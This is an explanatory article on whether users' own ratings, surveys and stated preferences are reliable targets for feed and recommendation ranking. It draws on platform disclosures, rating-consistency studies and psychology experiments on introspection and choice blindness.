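# How reliable are users' own reports as a target for recommendation and ranking?

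## Asking users what they want: background

A ranking system chooses which items a person sees and in what order. Social media feeds, video sites and online shops depend on one, and chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train a model to favour some answers over others. Most ranking systems learn from behaviour, such as what people click, how long they watch and what they share. The alternative is to ask people for self-reports, which are any answers they give about their own preferences, values or experience, such as star ratings, survey replies or slider settings. Large platforms now use self-reports in their rankings, and how much this helps depends on how reliable the answers are.

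### How a feed puts posts in order

The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published its code. Twitter released an earlier version in March 2023, and X released the code of its new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). As X (2026) describes it, the system first collects candidate posts from accounts the person follows and from a search of the whole network for posts that resemble the person's past interests. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

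For every post that remains, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this person will take each of fifteen actions. Liking, replying and reposting are on the list, and so are muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Final score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. After a few adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the highest-scoring ones.

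The weights matter a great deal. Twitter released a set in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. One reading, relayed by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, is that a like counted as much as half a retweet and a reply as much as 27 retweets.

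Suppose a viewer's feed has two candidate posts, a photograph of a friend's garden and a clip of two town councillors shouting at each other. Using invented probabilities, the viewer has a 10% chance of liking the photograph, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.054 = 0.114. The viewer has a 2% chance of liking the clip, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 2% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.56. The clip ranks first, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the photograph.

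Other feeds follow the same outline. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists the steps as gathering videos, reading signals about them, making predictions and ranking by score. The predictions include how long a person will watch a video and how likely they are to ask to see fewer videos like it.

### Why platforms use engagement, and why critics object

Engagement means recorded actions on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day of discussion among 18 participants from research institutions and platforms, including seven large platforms. It presents strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, meaning that users come back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users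 spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

These public figures measure time spent and posts seen, while the claim about retention relies on what the platforms told the workshop. The comparison feeds also used more than engagement predictions, so the results can't be credited to predicted engagement alone. Still, the commercial case for using engagement is clear enough, and engagement data is also free to collect. Likes and other interactions give Meta "billions of examples" to learn from.

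The practice also has a theory behind it, revealed preference, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) trace to work by Samuelson in 1938 in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. On this account, a viewer who keeps watching councillors shout wants to watch that. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked.

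Critics reply that a choice shows only what someone picked from the options they noticed, in the state they were in. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance…* (2024), a paper on online public debate, contrasts revealed preferences with considered preferences, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Many users deplore the heated tone of online debate but engage with outrage anyway. They may underestimate how much it harms them over time, lack better options, or give in to an impulse.

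Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that sharpens the objection. Observing a person's behavior cannot establish both what they prefer and how rational they are without an added assumption about what counts as acting well. For example, a record of someone watching videos until two in the morning is equally consistent with loving the videos and with wishing they could stop.

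People who run platforms have conceded part of this. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compared the company's older rules for guessing viewers' interests with what viewers said in a survey. Of the videos the rules marked as a true match, 48.3% were a match by the viewer's own account. That figure is calculated by treating the survey answers as correct, so it shows that the guesses and the answers disagreed, but not which was closer to what the viewers wanted.

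Stated preferences also have known weaknesses. Franklin and colleagues note that people do not always answer honestly and that the phrasing of a question can change their answers.

### The forms a self-report can take

| Form | What the person answers |
|---|---|
| Star rating | How good was this item, on a scale of one to five? |
| Thumbs | Good or bad? Interested or not? |
| Item-level survey | One specific question about one item, such as whether it was worth your time |
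| Whole-service survey | How was your experience of the service today, or over the past week? |
| Value questionnaire | Which things matter to you, in life or in a feed? |
| Slider | How much of this topic do you want to see? |
| Written request | In your own words, what do you want more or less of? |

A like expresses an opinion, but other users can see it, so a person may like a cousin's post to please the cousin. Cunningham and colleagues count likes as engagement, partly because of this visibility. They count a private "see less like this" as a user control because it directly changes what the feed shows.

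The forms also differ in who answers. Item-level surveys normally go to a random sample; on Facebook, a single question appears in a randomly chosen share of viewing sessions. People who ignore the question may still differ from those who answer it, which statisticians call nonresponse bias. Sliders and other settings are used only by people who look for them in a menu. Most platforms at the workshop said that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users touch such controls.

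Surveys about a whole service can reveal problems that no single item would show. In 2023 YouTube asked people whether their homepage had too many clickbait videos or too few from new channels, which are complaints about the mix more than about any one video. Questionnaires about users' values are more general still. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults who use social media, observes that researchers know little about how users weigh their values against one another. This matters for ranking because filling a feed's limited space requires trading some values against others.

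### What an answer can be about

Two people, or even the same person, can answer different questions about the same video. For example, a viewer comes across a clip of councillors shouting late in the evening, watches to the end and laughs.

Suppose a platform asks a viewer three questions about a funny clip. The viewer truthfully rates their enjoyment four out of five. They say they don't want more clips like it, because ten would be tiresome. They also say they would watch another if it appeared tomorrow, because they know their own habits. This third answer is a prediction of behaviour, so the platform can check it by waiting to see whether they watch.

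Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give, or keep, after thinking with adequate information and time. The next day the viewer learns that the clip left out the half hour in which the councillors apologised and settled the matter. Having thought about it, they would rather have seen the whole meeting or nothing. On a value questionnaire, the same person rates highly both civility, which the clip conflicts with, and keeping up with local affairs, which it helps with slightly.

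The viewer's answers don't contradict each other, but they lead to different rankings, so anyone who says the feed should "listen to users" still has to choose which answer to rank by. A system that ranks by enjoyment would send more clips of this kind, while one that ranks by wanting more would send fewer. Ranking by the forecast would be close to ordinary engagement ranking.

Meta has found cases in which users like a post and then ask to see less of the same. Several participants in the workshop had often seen significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Even a question that seems to be about one thing can cover several. Facebook asks viewers how well a video matches their interests, and Meta's research found that the match involves sound, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic. The company can't tell from a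 low score which of these was wrong.

Franklin and colleagues argue that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and that the demand for calm reflection is itself a preference that not everyone shares. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the preferences users endorse on reflection as real and the rest as noise.

### Reliability and validity

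The study of measurement distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If the viewer gives the clip four stars today and two next week, and nothing relevant has changed, the rating is unreliable. Validity is how far a measurement captures what its designer wants to capture. Validity requires some reliability, because an answer that varies at random cannot be a good guide to anything, but a consistent answer can still measure the wrong thing.

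Survey designers at platforms know this second case well. Several workshop participants said that people rarely answer anything other than four or five on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a standard to separate the fairly good from the very good. A viewer who always taps four is consistent but gives the platform almost no information. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" on which most of the options were favourable.

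The validity of a user's report also depends on what it is used to measure. YouTube acknowledges that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it still does not want to recommend them. The report may be a valid measure of satisfaction, but it doesn't measure the video's accuracy.

### From stars to sentences

Franklin and colleagues report that designers widely abandoned recommenders that used people's ratings because these predicted behaviour less well. Judging ratings this way rather assumes that behaviour is the right target, since a rating may differ from behaviour because it captures something that behaviour doesn't.

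YouTube's history illustrates most of the arguments above. In 2008 it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same page. By 2011 it had learned that people often clicked on videos without watching them. A tennis fan looking for match highlights, for example, could click on several videos and find only people talking about the match. YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. But people also spend hours on videos they later regret watching, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts their ratings.

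Facebook asked users in 2018 whether comments were of high or low quality, and in 2020 whether a kind of post was good for the world. In a 15-day test that year, adding predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Facebook later added the Show More and Show Less options, which Meta (2022) valued because they let people say directly what they want. By the time of the workshop, five of the seven platforms present were using item-level surveys. Meta's survey on Reels is now one of many inputs to ranking, and a video with high predicted interest gets a modest boost.

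The newest form is the written request. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced a way to ask for more or less of a topic temporarily, such as fewer posts about a television show the user has not caught up on. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) reported that Instagram extended its own personalisation tools to the main feed in June, though they do not help people who want more posts from accounts they follow. HotNews.ro's *Rețelele sociale vor să ne facă un „cadou”*, a Romanian overview of these tools, describes a YouTube feature that builds a separate feed from a written description, and TikTok sliders for broad topics such as sport and food. Facebook has since added requests in the user's own words, according to *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026). In each case the company keeps control of the ranking and treats the request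 as one signal. It is also unclear how many people will write requests, and workshop participants doubted that users who ignore a simple button would compose full sentences.

### Questions about the answers

Before platforms rank by what people say they want, they need to establish whether those answers are stable. A person who would rate the same video differently next month gives the system a poor target. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) raises a harder possibility, that people partly construct their preferences while using a recommender. They may then have no settled preference to report.

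A stable answer may still be wrong. The same paper argues that cognitive biases typically keep users from stating their preferences accurately, even in simple settings. How serious this is depends on the question, since people may accurately judge how much they enjoyed a video but not why. The platform also chooses the question, and may do so for reasons other than learning what users want. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers were consistent with its other measures of misinformation.

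Using people's answers as an optimisation target, the quantity that engineers build a ranking system to increase, may also change the answers. Once people know that a signal has consequences, they may change how they produce it. Some Twitter users, for example, have reported posts or accounts to help themselves or a cause. Creators also have reasons to learn what earns a high score. A five-star answer may not carry the same information when a system has selected every video in the feed to get one.

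## Whether people give the same rating twice

A person who gives a film four stars in March may give it three in April. They may have tapped carelessly, remembered the film differently or changed their mind about it, and the two numbers alone can't show which. Measurement theory deals with this by treating a self-report as a sum of parts:

Report = target + systematic bias + random error

The target is what the designer wants to measure, such as how much the person enjoyed the film. Systematic bias shifts answers in a predictable direction, as when someone adds a star to any film by a director they admire. Random error varies from one occasion to the next and averages to zero over many.

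To estimate random error, researchers ask the same people the same question twice and correlate the answers. A test-retest correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means that the first set is no help in predicting the second. If the target has not changed, and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large, then:

Test-retest correlation = 1 − (variance of random error ÷ variance of reports)

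Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A correlation of 0.83 means that random error makes up 17% of the variance in the ratings. The other 83% includes consistent bias as well as enjoyment. The admirer adds the extra star both times, so this bias doesn't lower the correlation.

### Studies that asked again

In *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995) measured how consistently people rated films, using an early recommender that ran by email. They sent each user a list of 500 titles and asked for a score from 1 to 10 for every film the user had seen. Six weeks later they asked 100 early users to score the same list again. Only 22 did, and three of those had evidently copied their first answers. For the remaining 19 people, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83.

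This is a very small sample. People willing to go through 500 titles twice are probably more careful than most (a case of nonresponse bias), and some may have remembered their earlier scores. Both would make the ratings look more reliable than those of ordinary users, while any real change of opinion over the six weeks would make them look less reliable. Hill and colleagues also asked about films people had already seen, so the study measures how consistently people judge a remembered film, not whether they would enjoy it equally on a second viewing.

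*I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) reports a larger study in which 118 people rated 100 films three times, with at least a day between the first two rounds and at least 15 days between the second and third. The root mean squared difference between two ratings of the same film ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars across the comparisons. The typical gap was therefore more than half a star, even though nobody had given the participants a reason to reconsider.

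### What this does to a ranking

An error of this size matters more when the items' ratings are close together. Suppose a person's ratings on a five-star service have a standard deviation of one star and the test-retest correlation of 0.83 that Hill and colleagues found. The random error then has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.83), or about 0.41 stars.

A person may enjoy one film half a star more than another and still rate it lower, because each rating has its own error. The error in the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.41 × √2, or about 0.58 stars. If the errors follow a bell curve, the film the person enjoyed less gets the higher rating about one time in five. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps, and for when the person rates each film four times and the service averages the ratings.

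| True gap between two films | Wrong order, one rating each | Wrong order, average of four ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a star | 33% | 20% |
| Half a star | 20% | 4% |
| One star | 4% | Less than 0.1% |

The calculation allows for fractions of a star. With whole stars, many of the close pairs would tie.

A single rating is therefore a good way to tell a film someone loved from one they disliked, but a poor way to order two films they liked about equally. Ranking often requires ordering films of similar appeal, because the system has already removed most of what the person would dislike. If filtering halves the true spread among the remaining films while the error stays at 0.41 stars, the test-retest correlation falls from 0.83 to about 0.55. It falls because the films differ less, not because the person rates them less carefully. A reliability figure from a list that runs from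 terrible films to favourites will therefore overstate the reliability of ratings that people give inside a well-filtered feed.

Random error also weakens the observed relationship between a rating and anything else. The standard formula is:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose that enjoyment and the tendency to watch similar films have a true correlation of 0.60, that ratings have a reliability of 0.83 and that the viewing record has a reliability of 0.70. A researcher would then observe a correlation of about 0.46. Anyone who took this figure as the extent to which enjoyment guides viewing would underestimate the relationship. The same problem affects any comparison of self-reports with behaviour, since both are noisy.

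### The floor on prediction error

From the reliability of 0.83, Hill and colleagues also calculated the highest correlation with people's ratings that a recommender could reach, which is its square root, 0.91. Even a recommender that knew each person's true opinion could not predict their ratings perfectly, because the ratings contain random error. Their own method reached 0.62, and the ratings of two nationally known film critics reached only 0.22, so the method could still improve considerably.

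Later researchers called this limit the magic barrier and usually express it as a minimum error. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, which presents a user study on a commercial film site, describes it as the lowest error to expect from any recommendation algorithm. Bellogín, Said and de Vries, in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, give the formula for estimating it from repeated ratings:

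Magic barrier = √(average of (first rating − second rating)²)

Amatriain and colleagues used this same measure of inconsistency. It overstates the floor because the gap between two ratings includes the error in both. If the two errors are independent, dividing by √2 gives the error in one rating. The range of 0.557 to 0.816 stars then becomes about 0.39 to 0.58 stars, and the 0.41 in the worked example is near the bottom of that range.

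Some people's ratings are harder to predict than others'. Bellogín and colleagues studied 6,299 repeated ratings from 306 users of Moviepilot, a film site with a scale from 0 to 100. They tested whether users who gave very different scores to films of the same kind were also more likely to change their scores when they rated a film again. The two tendencies were correlated, at roughly 0.3 to 0.45 in magnitude. A standard recommender had an average error of about 20 points for the half of users who scored similar films more consistently and 26 points for the other half.

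A simpler explanation for part of this is that people who use the whole scale have more room to differ from their earlier answers, and from a prediction, than people who score everything between 60 and 80. The overall spread of a person's scores, regardless of the kind of film, predicted their inconsistency almost as well (0.43). People who use the whole scale may be no less sure of their tastes.

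Services can reduce the error caused by inconsistent ratings by asking users to rate items again. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) used second ratings to remove noise from existing data and reported very significant gains in accuracy. They considered it impractical to have users re-rate everything, so they also studied the gains from repeating only some ratings. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* objects that this line of research concentrates on accuracy, whereas a recommender should give people a substantially personalised experience. The objection is fair, since removing noise makes ratings more reliable but not more valid.

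### Shifts that affect everyone in the same way

Some of the differences between two ratings that the magic barrier treats as noise have identifiable causes. Potter, who competed in the Netflix Prize to predict film ratings, found that a person's ratings depend on the ones they have just given. In an example quoted in *Netflix Prize (2009)*, someone who has just given four stars to each of three films will probably give a slightly better film five, but after a run of one-star films they might give the same film only four or three.

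Error that looks random is partly predictable from the previous ratings, so a model given those ratings can correct for it. But a model can also use the pattern only to forecast the next rating more accurately. The forecast would then improve because the model had learned about the rating session, but the user would not enjoy the film more as a result.

Services also influence ratings by displaying their own predictions. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, a 2003 study on the film site MovieLens, Cosley and colleagues asked users to re-rate films while the site displayed predicted ratings, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered. Users tended to move their ratings towards the displayed prediction. They also noticed something was wrong, and were less satisfied with the site when its predictions had been altered.

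In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Adomavicius and colleagues tested the effect on television programmes people had just watched. Participants saw a supposed prediction of how much they would like a programme, watched it and then rated it. Higher predictions led to higher ratings, and the effect depended on how reliable people believed the recommender was. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen beforehand.

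The experiments don't show whether a high prediction biased people's ratings or changed the target itself. People may have reported more enjoyment than they felt, or the prediction may have put them in a better mood for the programme, so that they did enjoy it more. In either case, when a service displays a prediction before collecting a rating, the rating partly reflects the prediction, and the service will look more accurate than it is.

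In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether an item's position in a feed works in the same way, with people assuming that whatever is at the top is good. They showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of ten posts from Reddit's popular feed and asked each person to choose one to three that they would like to read. Participants then rated six of the posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading. The researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different places.

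Posts in positions six to ten had about 40% lower odds of selection than the same posts at the top, but their ratings did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. Displaying the numbers of upvotes and comments made no significant difference either. This favours self-reports, since position distorted people's choices but had no detectable effect on their opinions. However, the test conditions were favourable, because participants had only ten posts to consider, all already popular, and the researchers directed their attention to each post they had to rate. In a real feed, people may never see the post in position forty, and so never form an opinion of it.

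The rating scale may also bias ratings. Cosley and colleagues found that people rated films fairly consistently across several different scales, which suggests that the scale matters less than whether people are shown predicted ratings. But on a whole-star scale, a person who would rate one film 3.6 and another 4.4 gives both four stars.

Mood and delay are harder to classify because each can act as a bias or as random error. A bad mood may lower every rating a person gives in one evening, which biases that evening's ratings. Over a year, good and bad moods may cancel out, in which case mood acts as random error. After a delay, people forget details of a film, which makes their ratings less precise. If they forget dull stretches faster than good scenes, their ratings also rise.

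### Why averaging only solves half the problem

If the errors are independent, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. An error of 0.41 stars falls to about 0.21 with four ratings and 0.04 with a hundred. This is why a film's average score can be very stable even though each person's rating is not.

Collecting more ratings does not reduce bias. If a misleading prediction raises every rating of a film by 0.3 stars, the average of a million ratings will also be 0.3 stars too high. A large sample can make this worse, because the average looks precise and people are less likely to question it.

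A bias damages a ranking when it favours some items over others. Displayed predictions do this, because predicting five stars for one film and three for another raises the first film's rating relative to the second's. A person who gives everything an extra star still puts films in the right order, and a service can subtract that person's average before comparing their ratings with other people's.

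Averaging over people gives a good estimate of what viewers think of a film in general, but a personalised feed has to predict what one viewer thinks, and that viewer has usually rated the film once or not at all. Recommenders therefore use ratings from people with similar tastes, as the email service of Hill and colleagues did. This reduces random error, but it assumes that the viewer resembles those people in the ways that matter for the rating.

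### When the preference itself changes

The test-retest formula assumes that people's opinions don't change between ratings. Someone who loved a comedy at first but has since tired of its jokes will rate it lower the second time. Both ratings may be accurate, but the difference lowers the correlation just as careless answers would.

A third round of ratings helps separate real changes of opinion from random error, because only real changes accumulate over time. Suppose that ratings one week apart correlate at 0.80 and ratings two weeks apart correlate at 0.72. Random error alone would give 0.80 both times. Dividing 0.72 by 0.80 suggests that opinions one week apart correlate at 0.90, and dividing 0.80 by 0.90 gives a reliability of about 0.89 after removing the effect of change. Amatriain and colleagues applied this method to their three rounds and estimated a reliability of 0.92. The method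 assumes that opinions drift gradually and that people don't answer from memory of their last rating.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, looked for the same distinction in more serious decisions. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

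On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The 20% rate is close to how often two films half a star apart ended up in the wrong order in the worked example.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people reached these answers. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then compared the predictions of each person's models across sessions, correcting for chance agreement. Finally, they split people at the midpoint on both measures to form four groups.

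| Answers to repeated choices | Fitted model across sessions | People | How the model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started simple and relied more and more on the main feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started more complex, then became simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed their weights considerably |

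Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found a choice difficult, weighed more features or took longer. But random error also produces more reversals in difficult choices, because a small error can change the answer when two options are almost equal. Random error may also make the fitted models unstable. Each model is based on only 60 answers, so a person who answers erratically will produce a different model each time even if their values never change. That may explain why instability in the answers and instability in the models had a correlation of 0.65.

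The timing of the sessions is better evidence of real change. Models trained on sessions further apart agreed less, which random error alone would not cause, but the correlation between time apart and agreement was weak (0.12 in magnitude). Among people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as the person made more choices. So some preferences probably did change within two weeks, though much of the inconsistency may still have been noise.

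Even a clear change can be hard to interpret. People who came to rely on a single feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired of reading about kidney patients. A designer would want to follow the new preference in the first case and ignore it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

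At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, ranked the features and could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these answers with the weights they had inferred from the choices. The scores matched the inferred weights less closely for the people whose choices were most consistent. These people had mostly relied on a few features but reported that more of them mattered. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear in the rankings or the written descriptions.

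The inferred weights are also estimates, and a feature can matter to someone without deciding many of their choices. But answering consistently and describing one's own reasons accurately seem to be separate abilities. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, also suggest this.

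## Whether people know what they like and why

A person who asks for fewer videos like the one they just watched has to know that they disliked it, identify what they disliked, and predict that they would dislike other videos with the same feature. People can be good at one of these and bad at another. Someone may know that a song annoys them but blame the singer when the problem is the drums, and so wrongly expect to enjoy an instrumental version.

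Psychologists have mostly tested how well people identify their reasons. Poor results are only weak evidence that people don't know what they like or can't predict what they will like.

### The stockings experiment

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked whether the reasons people give for their choices are correct. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

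The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They ran several other small experiments in which they changed one thing, measured its effect and asked people about it.

| What the researchers varied | Measured effect | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Position of identical stockings | Strong preference for the rightmost pair | Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its effect |
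| Word pairs that people memorised, such as "ocean-moon" | Doubled how often people later gave a related word, such as Tide when naming a detergent (from 10% to 20%) | Almost nobody mentioned the pairs, but about a third accepted an effect when asked |
| Whether a teacher was warm or cold in an interview | Large change in ratings of his looks, accent and mannerisms | People denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings |
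| A description of a messy crib in a sad story | None detected | 86% of those who read it said it increased the story's impact |
| Noise from a power saw during a film | None detected | 55% said it lowered at least one of their ratings |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by looking for a plausible cause, using general beliefs about what makes stockings good or stories sad, rather than by observing the actual cause. The crib experiment supports this, because people who read a version without the crib description predicted almost the same effect as readers of the full version reported. Both groups were wrong in the same way, so readers of the full version probably based their reports on a shared belief about sad stories.

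People can also reverse cause and effect. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), people watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. His looks and accent were the same in both. People who saw the cold interview said that his irritating accent and mannerisms had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made these seem irritating. Similarly, a viewer who dislikes a presenter might complain about the sound quality, and a platform that improved the sound would gain nothing.

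Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more, since a factor can contribute to a choice without being its main cause.

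Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to be right about the cause of their reactions when it is noticeable and plausible and there are few misleading alternatives. For example, if a stranger punches someone, the victim can accurately explain why they dislike the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson did not deny that people know what they like, and they accepted that a person usually knows more than any observer about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

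### Objections to the experiment

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that position may not have caused the choices. People may have examined the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the last. With identical pairs, this rule leads to the rightmost one. The apparent effect of position would then be a by-product of the rule, and people who denied that position had influenced them would have been right. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar explanation, that shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen everything.

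This doesn't explain why people failed to mention the rule. A commentary published with the article suggests that the experiment encouraged people to invent reasons, because the stockings were identical and nobody had a real reason to prefer one pair. Any difference in quality that people mentioned had to be wrong. The commentary compares this to testing someone's colour vision in dim light. People may be much better at reporting a reason when they have one.

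The objection is a good one, but it applies less well to a companion experiment in which 378 people compared four different nightgowns and again favoured the one on the right. Even if people's reasons are unreliable only when the options are very similar, this could still be a problem for feeds, because filtering leaves many items that a person likes almost equally. Reasons may then be unreliable for exactly the comparisons that are hardest to rank. People's judgments of which option is best are also doubtful in such cases. They said that one of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality, so they were wrong about the stockings as well as about why they chose them.

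*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection, that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. It argues that a person could be aware of the process without knowing the causes. For example, a shopper may be well aware of comparing, hesitating and settling on a pair without knowing what caused the choice. This may defend one kind of self-knowledge, but a platform that asks why someone disliked a video is asking about the cause.

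The broader dispute over unconscious influences continues. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that the evidence for such influences is only as good as the questions researchers use to measure awareness, but argue that Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

### How giving reasons can change the verdict

If people sometimes invent reasons, asking for them could do harm, because people may then adjust their opinions to fit. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested this by having 49 students taste five strawberry jams that, according to trained experts, ranged widely in quality. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half explained why they had chosen their university subject.

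The jam ratings of students who had explained their opinions of the jam had a correlation of only 0.11 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for students who had written about their field of study. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an excerpt from a later book by Newell and Shanks, reports these figures. The students who explained their opinions probably gave too much weight to features that were easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam was.

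In a second study, 243 students chose between university courses. One group analysed their reasons and another evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating many attributes made people's judgements more moderate, so they distinguished less between the courses. A platform that asks viewers to score a video's topic, sound, style and mood before giving an overall rating might likewise get overall ratings close to the middle.

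Newell and Shanks point out that most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their opinions, so the students may have forgotten some of the tastes. Five people in an early version of the experiment gave their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to be conclusive. The students' ratings also matched the reasons they had written down. This match may reflect pressure to be consistent, but it suggests they knew what they were basing their ratings on, even if they would have based them on something else had they not been asked for reasons.

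A student who disagrees with an expert about jam also isn't necessarily wrong, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, looked at whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat perched on a rope. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All the students then rated the posters, and each chose one to take home while nobody was watching.

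Of the students who had not given reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, the researchers phoned to ask, among other things, whether the students still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. On a combined satisfaction scale with an overall average of zero, the students who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others scored 0.26. The two groups had liked their posters about equally on the day they chose them.

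Wilson and colleagues think the students' original tastes came back once they had forgotten their reasons. A student might choose the cat poster because it is easy to say why it is funny, then tire of it on the wall. This can't be the whole explanation, because among students who chose a painting, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied than those who hadn't (−0.10 against 0.23), and the groups are too small to show why.

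The poster study is also indirect evidence about how well people predict what they will like. A student choosing a poster for their wall has to judge how much they will like it later, and those who had given reasons seem to have judged this less well. But nobody asked the students to state a prediction, so the study doesn't measure how accurate their predictions were.

Giving reasons may distort people's opinions less when they know the subject. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes when they explained them, but people who knew a lot did not. So asking film enthusiasts to explain their ratings may distort those ratings less than asking casual viewers to do the same.

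### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice blindness experiments test whether people notice when the choice they are explaining is not their own. In the original version, published by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose between two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the faces, then asked people why they had chosen the one they had just rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

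This is strong evidence that a fluent explanation of a decision doesn't have to come from the decision itself, but much weaker evidence that people had no preference between the faces. They may have had a slight preference and forgotten it, or found both faces so similar in appeal that the swap hardly mattered.

Strength of preference seems to matter. Wu reports that when experimenters reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed 33% to 50% of the changes at the time. That is a far higher share than in the experiments with faces, though the experiments differed in other ways too. People still missed at least half the changes, on subjects they often care about.

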